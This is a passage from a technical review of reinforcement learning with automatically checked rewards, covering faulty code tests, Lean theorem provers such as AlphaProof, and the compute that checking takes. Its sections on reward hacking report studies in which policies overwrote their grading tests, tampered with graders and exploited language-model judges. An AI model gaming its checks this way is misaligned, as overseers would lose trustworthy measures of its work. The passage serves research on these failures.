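False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Zhang then trained the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth in this share. For one of them, the statistical test was too weak to rule out growth, because it had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

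If training simply favours whatever passes, the share of wrong programs among those that pass should stay steady. In the example with 30 right programs and five wrong ones that pass, the wrong ones are 14% of the passing programs at both the start and the end. But with a steady share, a policy that passes more often also writes more of these wrong programs, so the flat trend does not mean that training had no effect on how often the policy writes them.

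The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang looked at 11 recurring errors, each a particular wrong output on a particular exercise. Nine of them made up at least as large a share of false positives before training as after. The most common error came from 55 programs, all different, so the policy had not settled on one program to repeat. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

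In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so the updates from those groups reinforced only false positives. Some of these programs were actually correct but were counted as false positives because the added tests had faults of their own. In groups where both correct programs and false positives passed, the reward did not favour the false positives.

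There was slight evidence of damage on unseen exercises with weak original tests. After training on the added tests, the main model scored 1.60 points higher on 47 of these exercises and 0.03 points higher on the other 81 MBPP exercises. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and one of the other models showed a difference of about 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

### Why the results were so different

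Differences in model size and training length can't fully explain why faulty tests harmed the arithmetic models but not the programming models. The smaller arithmetic model had 1.7 billion parameters, close to the 1 to 1.5 billion in the programming experiment, and the training lengths, 500 and 400 steps, were also similar.

A more likely explanation is that the word "python" earned the reward on every arithmetic problem, so whatever the model learned about it on one problem was useful on all the others. A bug that the tests for one MBPP exercise miss usually earns nothing on the next exercise, so the policy has no general habit to learn from it. This also limits what a score on unseen exercises can show, because a policy could learn wrong answers to dozens of its training exercises and still do as well as before on new ones.

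Accidental faults can also reward general habits. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task where models had to find the rule behind some labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the submitted rule gave the right labels, and trained models learned to list the labels one by one. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In another study, a language model judged the answers, and stock phrases could sway its judgments. 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

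Plesner and colleagues saw a similar result in programming when, instead of running the tests, they used a language model to predict whether each would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, and they did not establish what the policy had exploited.

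Ordinary test suites can also have general weaknesses. With nilenso's reward function, for example, a premature exit earns undeserved reward on any task. Zhang's models might have behaved very differently if they had found a shortcut like that.

### When a model learns to cheat

Gupta and Joshi summarize *Countdown-Code*, in which the policy could overwrite the tests that graded it. Without earlier examples of cheating, two of eight models learned to hack the tests, and true performance levelled off. After supervised training that included such examples, two of six learned to hack, and performance collapsed. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts. So a model can discover this kind of shortcut without having seen it, but prior exposure appears to make the result worse.

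The survey also covers experiments by Wu and Tang in which the policy's first attempts to tamper with the grader failed and became less frequent, before it found a method that worked. In the end, the model Phi-4-mini hacked the grader in 99.9% of its rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A developer who checked while attempts were infrequent might have concluded that tampering was no longer a risk.

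A model that learns to cheat on its task may also become misaligned more broadly, pursuing aims its developers did not intend in other situations. Zhang cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence of this. Zhang suggests that the spread depends on the behaviour amounting to cheating, which an honest bug does not. A policy whose code mishandles all-negative lists has not broken a rule, so it has no rule-breaking to carry over to other tasks. The MBPP experiment did not test this idea because it measured only programming.

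Stopping the hacking may not undo what the model has learned. Zhang also cites *Proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), in which the rate of hacking fell to 3% when the reward was accurate, but the model kept the ability to hack. A low rate of hacking in training is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do with a less accurate verifier.

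### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. A better comparison would train models of several sizes from one family on the same programming exercises. One set of runs would use thorough tests, another would use the weak original tests, and a third would use thorough tests with a loophole that works on every exercise. Each run would last several thousand steps, with regular checks.

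If shortcuts that work on every exercise are the main danger, even small models should lose ability in the runs with the loophole, and the weak tests should do little harm at any model size. If model size or training time matters more, the weak tests should do more harm as either increases. The researchers would need to measure true correctness on the training exercises as well as on new ones, because a bug that earns reward on only one exercise may not appear anywhere else.

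An experiment could test the effect of prior knowledge by giving some models a description of the loophole before training. If only those models exploit it, the difference lies in knowing about the loophole, not in the ability to use it. The comparison would need enough runs to tell a model that never finds the loophole from one that finds it late.

To explain wider misbehaviour, researchers would need one more comparison, between models told that the loophole is forbidden and models told that it is allowed. Both groups would have to use the loophole about equally often, and researchers would then give them unrelated tasks with opportunities to deceive or cause harm. If only the models told it was forbidden behaved worse on those tasks, that would support the idea that misbehaviour spreads because models learn to cheat. If both groups became equally worse, rewarding wrong work might be enough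 to cause the harm, even when the loophole is allowed.

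## AlphaProof and the Lean provers that followed

Lean seldom accepts a wrong proof, so the harder problem in training a prover is finding enough training material. Developers need many formal statements of suitable difficulty, and the model must prove some of them before it can receive any reward.

### OpenAI's 2022 prover

An early solution was to train a prover on its own successful proofs. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a 774-million-parameter language model to propose Lean tactics. The model had already learned from web text, mathematical writing and the human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

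Proposing a tactic is harder than choosing a chess move because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. In one problem that OpenAI published, the model had to prove that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n! is a perfect square whenever n is at least 9. It began with `use n + 1`, which gives n + 1 as the square root. The model had to come up with that expression itself, and Lean's algebra tactics could then finish the proof.

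Each proof search ran for up to 512 rounds. In each round, the software took the most promising unproved goal, the model proposed eight tactics for it, and Lean ran them. To rank the goals, the model also predicted how many more steps each would need.

The researchers ran these searches on a large collection of statements, added the steps of any new proofs to the training data, and trained the model again. The improved model could prove harder statements, and those proofs became training data for the next round. This method, called expert iteration, needs a supply of statements but no human proofs of them.

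The best evidence that retraining helped comes from 5,600 inequalities that the researchers generated by combining well-known ones. Over eight rounds of retraining, the model proved six of the 800 with the deepest combinations, while repeated searches without retraining proved none.

The researchers also translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand to prepare the model for school competitions, and the model eventually proved 100 of them. They tested it on miniF2F, a set of 488 formal problems from mathematics competitions and similar sources, split evenly between validation and testing. The table shows the percentage of the test problems that each version proved.

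| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 25.9 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| Expert iteration on Mathlib theorems | 27.2 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| The same, plus inequalities and exercises | 29.6 | 34.5 | 36.6 |

Expert iteration added at most three to four points, while giving the original model 64 attempts instead of one added nearly eight. OpenAI announced a rise over earlier work from 29.3% to 41.2%, but those figures match the results for eight attempts on the validation half. On the test half, the rise was from 29.2% to 34.5%. Polu and colleagues reported that the model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial reasoning steps and that the full training run took about 2,000 GPU-days.

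### A million problems for AlphaProof

Polu and colleagues suggested that machine translation might eventually supply more statements. Google DeepMind did this on a large scale for AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). This produced 80 million Lean statements, an average of about 80 per problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

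Many of these translations were inaccurate, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training. AlphaProof's prover works only from the Lean statement, and its proof is checked against that same statement, so a mistranslation gives it a different problem to solve. In software repair, by contrast, a task goes wrong when the tests don't match the written request.

The new problem may be false. Suppose the original asks for a proof that n² + n is even for every natural number n, and the translation has n² + 1 instead. This fails for n = 2, where it gives 5. During its main training, AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements, and it could have disproved this one as follows:

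```lean
theorem wrong : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, (n * n + 1) % 2 = 0 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 2
  omega
```

The symbol `¬` means "not". The proof assumes the claim, applies it to 2, and lets `omega` find the contradiction. Lean can check this as reliably as any other proof, and the prover practices finding counterexamples. Hubert, one of the project's leaders, says in *DeepMind's latest*, a November 2025 news article, that approximate translations can be useful in many ways.

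The prover learns very little from some mistranslations. A statement with an impossible condition, such as a natural number below zero, takes one tactic to prove. Other mistranslations may be so hard that the prover never proves or disproves them. Mistranslations are harmless only in training, because a proof presented as the answer to a particular problem has to be about that problem.

### Searching for a proof

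AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on 300 billion tokens of text and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic a person used. Given a goal, the network proposes tactics and estimates how far the goal is from a complete proof.

AlphaProof's search adapts AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for learning chess, shogi and Go. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which presents an open prover that closely follows AlphaProof, describes the search as repeating three steps. First, the software moves down the tree of goals and picks one to work on. Next, the network proposes tactics for that goal, Lean runs them, and the software discards any that fail. Finally, the software uses the network's estimate for the new goals to update the values of the goals above them.

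A tactic can split one goal into several, and the prover has to prove them all. For example, the prover could use induction to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It would then have to prove the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. The search can work on these two goals separately, so a failed attempt at one doesn't affect progress on the other.

In Kripner and Straka's version, the reward for a finished proof is the negative of its depth, the number of tactics on its longest branch. If a proof by induction uses one tactic for the case n = 0 and three for the induction step, its longest branch has four tactics, including the induction tactic, and the reward is −4. A proof that used six tactics in a single chain would earn −6. This reward therefore trains the prover to favor short proofs that divide the problem into parts.

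### Choosing which statements to attempt

AlphaProof's scheduler uses weights to choose among 80 million statements, so that the system doesn't spend most of its time on problems that are too easy or too hard. Statements the developers class as "interesting" have a weight of 1.0, undecided ones 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001, and disproved ones zero.

Kripner and Straka, who use a similar scheduler, explain how the classes work. Each statement gets a number of initial attempts (eight in AlphaProof). The scheduler then lowers the weight of statements the prover has never proved and of those it has proved many times in a row (12 in AlphaProof). New statements and those the prover proves only sometimes keep the highest weight.

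Suppose 1,000 statements include 100 interesting ones, 500 undecided, 300 fully proved and 100 disproved. The prover would make about two thirds of its attempts on the 100 interesting statements and nearly all the rest on the undecided ones, so it would rarely return to the other 400.

This deals with the same problem as discarding GRPO groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. But AlphaProof also searches longer each time it retries a statement after a failure. The first attempt gets 250 search steps, and each failure raises the limit by 17%, up to a maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures.

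Kripner and Straka's scheduler also lowers the weight of any statement that already has a one-tactic proof, because the prover can't find a shorter one. This removes many of the mistranslated statements that are trivial to prove.

### Training on one hard problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn while trying to solve them. It generates up to millions of variants of a problem and trains on the ones it can prove or disprove. For a claim about all positive integers, a variant might cover only even numbers or use a weaker bound. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* explains that the resulting changes to the network's weights apply only to that problem.

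When the prover would otherwise earn no reward on a problem, test-time reinforcement learning makes the problem easier to approach by training the prover on variants of it. Proofs of the variants may use steps that the original also needs. However, the system has to train again for each problem it treats this way.

Google DeepMind used the method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

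The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems required finding an answer before proving it. According to a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted in the online thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied hundreds of candidate answers, including the right one in every case. AlphaProof therefore contributed the proofs but not the initial guesses.

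### Solve rates by subject and compute

Both unsolved problems in 2024 were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Hubert and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger set of past IMO problems. The table gives the percentage solved at different amounts of compute per problem, measured in time on a TPU, Google's machine-learning processor.

| Compute per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
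|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much compute as the first. With that increase, the success rate rose by 28 points in algebra and nine in combinatorics. Lean checks proofs in both subjects equally reliably, so the difference must come from the statements, the training data or the prover.

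One possible reason is that Lean's tactics automate more of the algebra. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO has two main steps. It applies a known inequality about weighted averages, then calls `nlinarith`, a tactic for proving inequalities, with a few well-chosen expressions as hints. Combinatorics problems often require inventing an arrangement or a way of counting, which no tactic automates.

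The step from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days combines a hundredfold increase in compute with a change of method, so the whole gain can't be credited to training on variants. For each tenfold increase in compute, AlphaProof gained about three points in algebra while it only searched and about seven once it trained on variants. The gain per tenfold increase also rose in combinatorics, from about one point to two, but fell in number theory, from nine to four and a half. This suggests that training on variants helps in algebra and combinatorics, but a fair test would give ordinary search 50 TPU-days too.

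Results on problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students, were less consistent. The success rate in analysis rose from 40.1% to 64.3% over the same range. In geometry it fell from 39.5% at 12 TPU-hours to 30.0% at 50 TPU-days, so using more compute and a different method did not always help.

### Writing the whole proof at once

Many later provers write a complete proof before Lean checks anything. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, all from 2025, are language models that reason in text and then write the proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search (2026)*, these open systems have stronger base models and richer training, which sometimes replace explicit search. The reward is usually a pass or fail for the completed proof.

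A model that writes whole proofs must predict how each tactic will change the goal, because Lean gives it no feedback as it writes. If it mispredicts the effect of the third tactic, it may write 20 more for a goal that does not exist. A search prover receives the actual goal from Lean after every step.

Generating whole proofs lets developers start with an existing language model and use ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas a search prover needs special training data, an interface that can return to any earlier goal, and software to manage the search tree. Kripner and Straka had to convert human proofs from Mathlib into trees before training, and they could not convert and verify 9.53% of them.

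The distinction has become less sharp. Goedel-Prover-V2 includes self-correction, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover relies heavily on feedback from Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to divide a theorem into subgoals, as a search tree does. Kimina-Prover also added test-time reinforcement learning, which AlphaProof used at the IMO.

### Why GRPO neglects rare proofs

He et al. found that GRPO made a Lean prover better when it had a few attempts at each theorem but worse when it had hundreds. This follows from how often the policy finds each proof. Suppose it can prove one theorem on 20% of attempts and another on only 0.5%. Nearly every large group of attempts includes a proof of the first, but fewer than 4% of groups of eight include a proof of the second, so training seldom has a chance to reinforce it.

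Suppose training raises the model's success rate on the first theorem from 20% to 60% but lowers its rate on the second from 0.5% to 0.05%, as the policy concentrates on the kinds of proof it writes most often. The model does much better with a single attempt at each theorem. But with 500 attempts at each, it would almost certainly have proved the first theorem even before training, while its chance of proving the second falls from 92% to 22%.

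Even when a rare proof appears, GRPO gives it no extra credit. In a group with six copies of a common proof, one rare proof and one failure, all seven proofs receive an advantage of +0.38, so the common proof is reinforced six times and the rare one only once.

A bonus for unlikely proofs changes this. Suppose the common proof earns 0.8 and the rare one earns 1. In the same group, the advantages become +0.27 for each common proof and +0.98 for the rare one. Even when all eight attempts succeed, a single rare proof gets +2.65 and each common proof gets −0.38. Penalizing correct proofs only makes sense if the policy already finds them easily and can write them less often without harm.

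Polu and colleagues' earlier method may have reduced the problem. They removed duplicate proof steps across all rounds of training, so each step counted once, however often the model had found it. They did this to keep training stable and did not test its effect on rare proofs.

### Credit for individual tactics

Giving a whole proof a single pass-or-fail reward also wastes information. If the first 19 tactics of a proof are sound and the 20th fails, GRPO makes all 20 less likely. Lean reports where the error occurred, so a trainer could avoid penalizing the earlier tactics, or reward them.

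But a tactic that runs without an error can still be a mistake. This theorem says that either 2 or 3 is even:

```lean
theorem one_is_even : 2 % 2 = 0 ∨ 3 % 2 = 0 := by
  right
  omega
```

The `right` tactic selects the second claim, that 3 is even, as the one to prove. Lean accepts this step, and the error appears only when `omega` fails to prove that false claim. A reward based on the error's location would credit `right` and penalize `omega`. The correct proof replaces `right` with `left` and keeps `omega`.

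Rewarding each accepted tactic would also encourage unnecessary steps. In one of Kripner and Straka's runs, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the prover had already faced on the same branch. Their software rejects these tactics. Without such a rule, a policy rewarded for each tactic could go in circles and collect a reward at every step.

Search provers get more informative credit because they receive the result of each tactic. When a branch ends in a proof, every goal along it has a known distance from the end, and the network learns to predict that distance. Labels from search also contain errors. Polu and colleagues counted a goal as a failure if the search reached it but did not prove it, even though some of those goals were provable and the search had only prioritized others.

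Credit for individual tactics is therefore most useful as a supplement to the final verdict. For example, a trainer could neither reward nor penalize the tactics before the first error, and give positive reward only for finished proofs. The policy would then gain nothing from adding tactics to a proof that fails.

### The provers in late 2026

MiniF2F is no longer a useful test for the strongest systems. The table shows the scores Kripner and Straka report for its test half. The developers produced these results themselves, with different numbers of attempts, Lean versions and amounts of compute.

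| Prover | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Search over separate goals | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | Best-first search | 72.95% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | Best-first search | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 88.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | Search with a general model | 95.1% |
| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs with Lean feedback | 99.6% |

NanoProof's low score is still notable because its developers trained it from scratch on modest equipment. They began with 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, added 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 97,000 machine-translated statements. The reinforcement learning took 45 hours on eight GPUs, with two more machines running Lean. Kripner and Straka estimate that the whole project used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. They released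 the data, code and weights, so other groups can repeat the training.

NanoProof cannot solve IMO or Putnam problems, but other systems now do so regularly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification (2026)* collects results on the 2025 Putnam problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines a trained prover with tree search and reasoning in ordinary language, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Mistral has released Leanstral, an open agent meant for large research formalizations.

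Developers have also applied their provers to open research questions, especially the problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728 (2026)* describes how GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument in ordinary language and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, completed on 6 January 2026. The write-up identifies no earlier solution in the literature and describes #728 as the first recognized Erdős problem that AI had solved autonomously. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again the same day to simplify the finished proof.

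Comparisons on such problems are hard to interpret. *h1 (2026)* compares the prover h1 with AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, on six Erdős problems. Its main cost comparison covers only the five that every system solved at least once. On the sixth, every h1 attempt hit Lean's time limit. The average cost of a proof also counts only sets of attempts that succeeded. If ten sets cost $20 each and two succeed, the reported average is $20, although the developer has spent $100 per proof. The paper separately reports failure rates and h1's average spending with failures included, both of which a buyer would need.

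### How much of the progress comes from the reward

Polu and colleagues' comparison is still the most direct evidence that the reward helps. With the same compute, searching and retraining on the results proved more Mathlib theorems than searching alone, and only retraining worked on the hardest inequalities. The effect on competition problems was much smaller. The choice of training statements also mattered. Adding inequalities and exercises to the Mathlib theorems increased the gain on miniF2F with one attempt from 1.3 points to 3.7.

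AlphaProof used a larger network, far more statements, a different search method and much more compute than OpenAI's prover, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. Its table does show that search matters, because success in number theory rose from 38.6% to 61.3% with no further training.

Stronger base models account for some of the progress since then. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner took BFS-Prover-V2 to 95.1%, nine points above the score of its own 32-billion-parameter model alone. Numina-Lean-Agent is a clearer case because its developers did not train a specialized prover. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, tools for working in Lean, and it solved as many Putnam problems as AxiomProver. The model behind Claude Code may still have had other training with verifiable rewards.

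Large base models also make methods hard to compare. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining BFS-Prover's base model took about a thousand times as much compute as all of NanoProof's training. BFS-Prover's developers argue that simple best-first search can beat an AlphaZero-style search when the policy is a large pretrained model. It is unclear whether that would also hold for a prover like NanoProof, which searches separate goals and has a trained estimate of their difficulty.

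AI systems can do well in mathematics competitions without a formal checker. Google DeepMind tested a Gemini system that reasoned in ordinary language on the 2024 IMO problems, alongside AlphaProof, and reported promising results. A participant in the *AlphaProof Paper* thread notes that its 2025 entry used Gemini directly, without Lean. Such a system doesn't need problems translated into formal language and can use any mathematics it can write about, but someone has to judge whether its proofs are right. A few experts can grade the answers to six problems, but a training run that produces millions of attempts needs another way to check them. Lean can do this if the problems are in formal language.

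## The time and machines that checking takes

Lean can check millions of proofs without an expert, but every check takes processor time, and a policy can't learn from a rollout until its check finishes. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in a GRPO run. At each step, a prover with 8 billion parameters used eight GPUs to write eight proofs for each of 128 theorems. Lean then took about 420 seconds to check the 1,024 proofs with 64 parallel processes. Writing the proofs and updating the weights took about 630 seconds, so checking took about 40% of each step.

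### One Lean check

Nearly every proof in a training run uses Mathlib, and loading it often takes longer than checking the proof. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that avoids loading it each time. When the training software sends a proof, the server splits it into a header (the lines that import libraries) and a body. It then looks for an idle Lean process that has already loaded that header and sends it only the body. The process checks the proof and returns any error messages and the time taken, which the training software converts into a reward. The process stays open for the next proof with the same header.

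Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, timed this server against two alternatives on 5,000 competition proofs, using an eight-core machine. One alternative starts a new Lean process for every proof. The other is AXLE, a public service from the company Axiom Math. AXLE also keeps Mathlib loaded but runs each proof in its own sandboxed process.

| Method | Median time | 90% finish within | Proofs per second |
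|---|---|---|---|
| New Lean process each time | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |

Starting Lean and loading Mathlib added about four seconds to a check that otherwise took less than one second. The time saved by reusing the loaded library depends on the machine and the software. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a saving of about ten seconds per check.

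AXLE takes an extra 0.3 seconds because it gives each request a clean start. In a shared process, a proof that changes settings, adds definitions or uses up memory could affect the next proof. AXLE discards these changes after each request, and a crash in one request doesn't stop the others.

The median check time is a poor guide to how many machines a training run needs. The Kimina server worked on eight proofs at a time and finished 2.13 per second, so the average check took about 3.8 seconds, five times the median. A minority of slow proofs used most of the processor time. Dos Santos and colleagues report an average of 0.051 seconds per proof, which is the total elapsed time divided by the number of proofs. Because 64 cores were working in parallel, each proof occupied a core for about 3.2 seconds on average.

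### One check of a coding agent's work

A coding agent needs a working copy of a software project to work in. The service that Zarov and colleagues used to train Avalon-M1 starts a container on demand for each session. It uses Kubernetes, which distributes containers across many machines, and gVisor, which isolates the host's operating system from untrusted code. The service sends all of the agent's commands to the same container because it holds the agent's edited files. After the environment has scored the agent's work, the service removes the idle container.

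The container's image already includes the libraries, so the step equivalent to loading Mathlib is copying the image to the machine that needs it. If each of the roughly 800,000 tasks in the Qwen team's SWE-Universe had an image with just one gigabyte of data not shared with other images, the images would take up about 800 terabytes. A training machine can keep only a small part of that on its own disk and has to fetch the rest over the network. The tasks that the team makes by adding bugs need less storage because several of them share one image.

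A Lean process is free for another check within seconds, but an agent's container has to stay open for the whole rollout, including the time the model spends writing commands. In the Avalon-M1 run, the time limit for a rollout rose from two hours to just over five. The run began with 200 groups of 16 rollouts per step, or 3,200 rollouts. If they all ran at once and each container needed four gigabytes of memory, the service would need about 13 terabytes, most of it for containers waiting for the model.

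When a rollout also involves start-up, storage and waiting, the final test run may take a small part of the total time and computing resources. A developer who speeds up only the tests may therefore see little improvement.

### A worked training step

Suppose a training step has 512 programming tasks with 16 rollouts each, which makes 8,192 checks. If each check takes ten seconds on one core, the checks need 81,920 core-seconds, or 80 seconds on 1,024 cores. If the model takes 240 seconds to write the programs and checking starts only when it has finished, the step takes 320 seconds. The accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that run the model) are idle for a quarter of that time. This leaves out the weight update, which would add the same amount to every case below.

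Suppose one program loops endlessly until a 300-second time limit stops it. Each core runs eight programs in turn, so if the looping program is last on its core, it starts after 70 seconds and ends after 370.

| Case | Wait after generation | Whole step | Accelerators idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks take 10 s | 80 s | 320 s | 25% |
| One check runs for 300 s | 370 s | 610 s | 61% |
| The same, with 2,048 cores | 330 s | 570 s | 58% |
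| The same, with 1,024 cores and a 30 s limit | 100 s | 340 s | 29% |

The looping program adds only 0.35% to the total processor time but nearly doubles the length of the step. Even if only one check in 10,000 reaches the time limit, 56% of steps with 8,192 checks will include at least one such delay.

Whether extra cores are worth buying depends on what causes the wait. Suppose the run uses 128 accelerators, each costing as much per hour as 50 cores. If no program gets stuck in a loop, doubling the cores shortens the step from 320 to 280 seconds and leaves the cost per step almost unchanged, because the accelerators spend less time idle. If a program does get stuck, doubling the cores makes each step cost about 6% more, because most of the wait is for a single check that uses one core.

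Milikic and colleagues found a similar limit in a separate test of their Lean system. Doubling the number of Lean processes from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15%, and increasing it to 96 added less than 1%. They attribute this to the slowest checks, but the machine may also have had too few cores. In tests by Xin and colleagues, throughput stopped rising at eight simultaneous requests on an eight-core machine.

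### What faster Lean checks cost

Keeping Mathlib loaded nearly doubled the speed of the Kimina server. On 64 cores, it checked 9,419 proofs in 7 minutes 56 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 28 seconds when it started a fresh process for each proof. With Mathlib still loaded but only eight cores, the same proofs took 42 minutes 40 seconds, so eight times as many cores made checking 5.4 times faster.

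The main drawback of warm processes is their memory use. Dos Santos and colleagues ran these tests on a machine with 540 gigabytes of memory, or 7.5 per core. Another drawback is that each process can check proofs only against the version of Lean and Mathlib it has loaded. When Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs with two versions of Lean, 259 verdicts changed, and in 247 of those the newer version rejected a proof that the older one had accepted. A developer who upgraded the server during a training run would also slightly change the reward.

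Search provers need a different kind of reuse because they return many times to a half-finished proof. Kripner and Straka ran their search through the Lean REPL, a program that accepts one tactic at a time. An early version of the REPL didn't use the kernel to check what each tactic had built, so it accepted 12 false proofs that their prover found on the validation half of miniF2F.

An update in April 2025 closed the gap by having the kernel recheck the whole proof so far after every tactic. For a proof with 20 tactics, that means checking 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps instead of 20. The update also rejected valid proofs that split into branches, because from within one branch the other still looks unfinished. Kripner and Straka wrote a version that checks only the part each new tactic adds, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. They still check every finished proof in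 ordinary Lean.

Stricter checks of finished proofs are far slower. AXLE's proof verifier assumes that the kernel has already checked everything in the loaded file, while two other tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, check it again. On 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, the median times were 0.97 seconds for AXLE, 10.1 for SafeVerify and 95.7 for Comparator, which failed to finish 62 of the requests within ten minutes. At the throughput Xin and colleagues measured on one 16-core machine, a batch of 1,024 proofs would take about 40 minutes with AXLE and 11 hours with Comparator.

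AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished, which suggests that AXLE, the faster check, is good enough for ordinary use. This agreement is weaker evidence that AXLE is good enough for training, because training would reward the policy for any proof that only AXLE accepts. A developer could run AXLE on every rollout and the stricter Comparator on a sample of the rewarded proofs.

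### Running fewer tests

The simplest way to check code in less time and on fewer machines is to run fewer tests. Themis, for example, cut its test suites to a fifth of their size, and the smaller suites caught slightly fewer wrong programs.

Stopping at the first failed test saves time without changing a pass/fail verdict. Suppose eight programs are each checked against 20 tests that take half a second each. Three programs are correct, and the other five fail on the third test. Running every test takes 80 seconds, and stopping early takes 37.5. The saving shrinks as the policy improves, because a correct program must run every test. If seven of the eight programs were correct, stopping early would still take 71.5 seconds.

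Early stopping also rules out partial credit, including VeRPO's weighted version, because tests that a failed program would have passed may never be run.

A developer can also stop the rollout itself. Zarov and colleagues end each rollout at its time limit and give the agent whatever reward it has earned by then. They focused on tasks where unfinished work can be scored, such as rebuilding a program, where the score is the share of tests passed. A slow rollout can then earn some reward without delaying training indefinitely. But an agent that spends most of its time on groundwork may earn less than one that quickly passes the easy tests, even if the groundwork would have led to a better result in the end.

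### Checking during generation, and training on older rollouts

Checking can begin as soon as each rollout ends. In the worked step, if the programs finish at an even rate over the 240 seconds, about 340 cores can keep up, and the accelerators wait only ten seconds for the last result. In practice, many rollouts may finish close together near the end, so the service needs spare cores. The accelerators also still wait 300 seconds if the last program generated is the one that loops, because its check can't start any earlier.

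Asynchronous training removes that wait by training the policy on other rollouts in the meantime. In the best case, the accelerators in the example step are never idle, and the step takes 240 seconds, down from 320 without the looping program and 610 with it. The looping program's group can't be used until that program's verdict arrives, because GRPO needs the rewards of the whole group. By then the policy has gone through one or two more updates.

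Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 this way. Their software starts new groups of rollouts continuously, and a group that starts under one version of the policy can finish several updates later. The software can limit how old a rollout may be, but they didn't set a limit. The same chips generate rollouts and update the weights, so generation stops during each update. The software moves unfinished rollouts out of the chips' memory and resumes them afterwards, so a long rollout can contain text from several versions of the policy.

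Learning from old rollouts makes the updates less accurate. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 when it generated the rollout and now gives it 0.3. The ratio of new to old is 1.5, which is outside GRPO's usual range, so a passing result no longer raises that token's probability. As the policy changes further, more of the old rollout stops affecting the update. Zarov and colleagues used a method that weights tokens by this ratio and caps it at 5, which keeps more of the old data in use but makes the update depend more on an earlier policy's behavior.

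A run that trains on rollouts as they finish will begin with the tasks that the policy completes quickly. Long rollouts, which may include the hardest tasks, arrive later and come from older versions of the policy.

### Time limits that reject correct proofs

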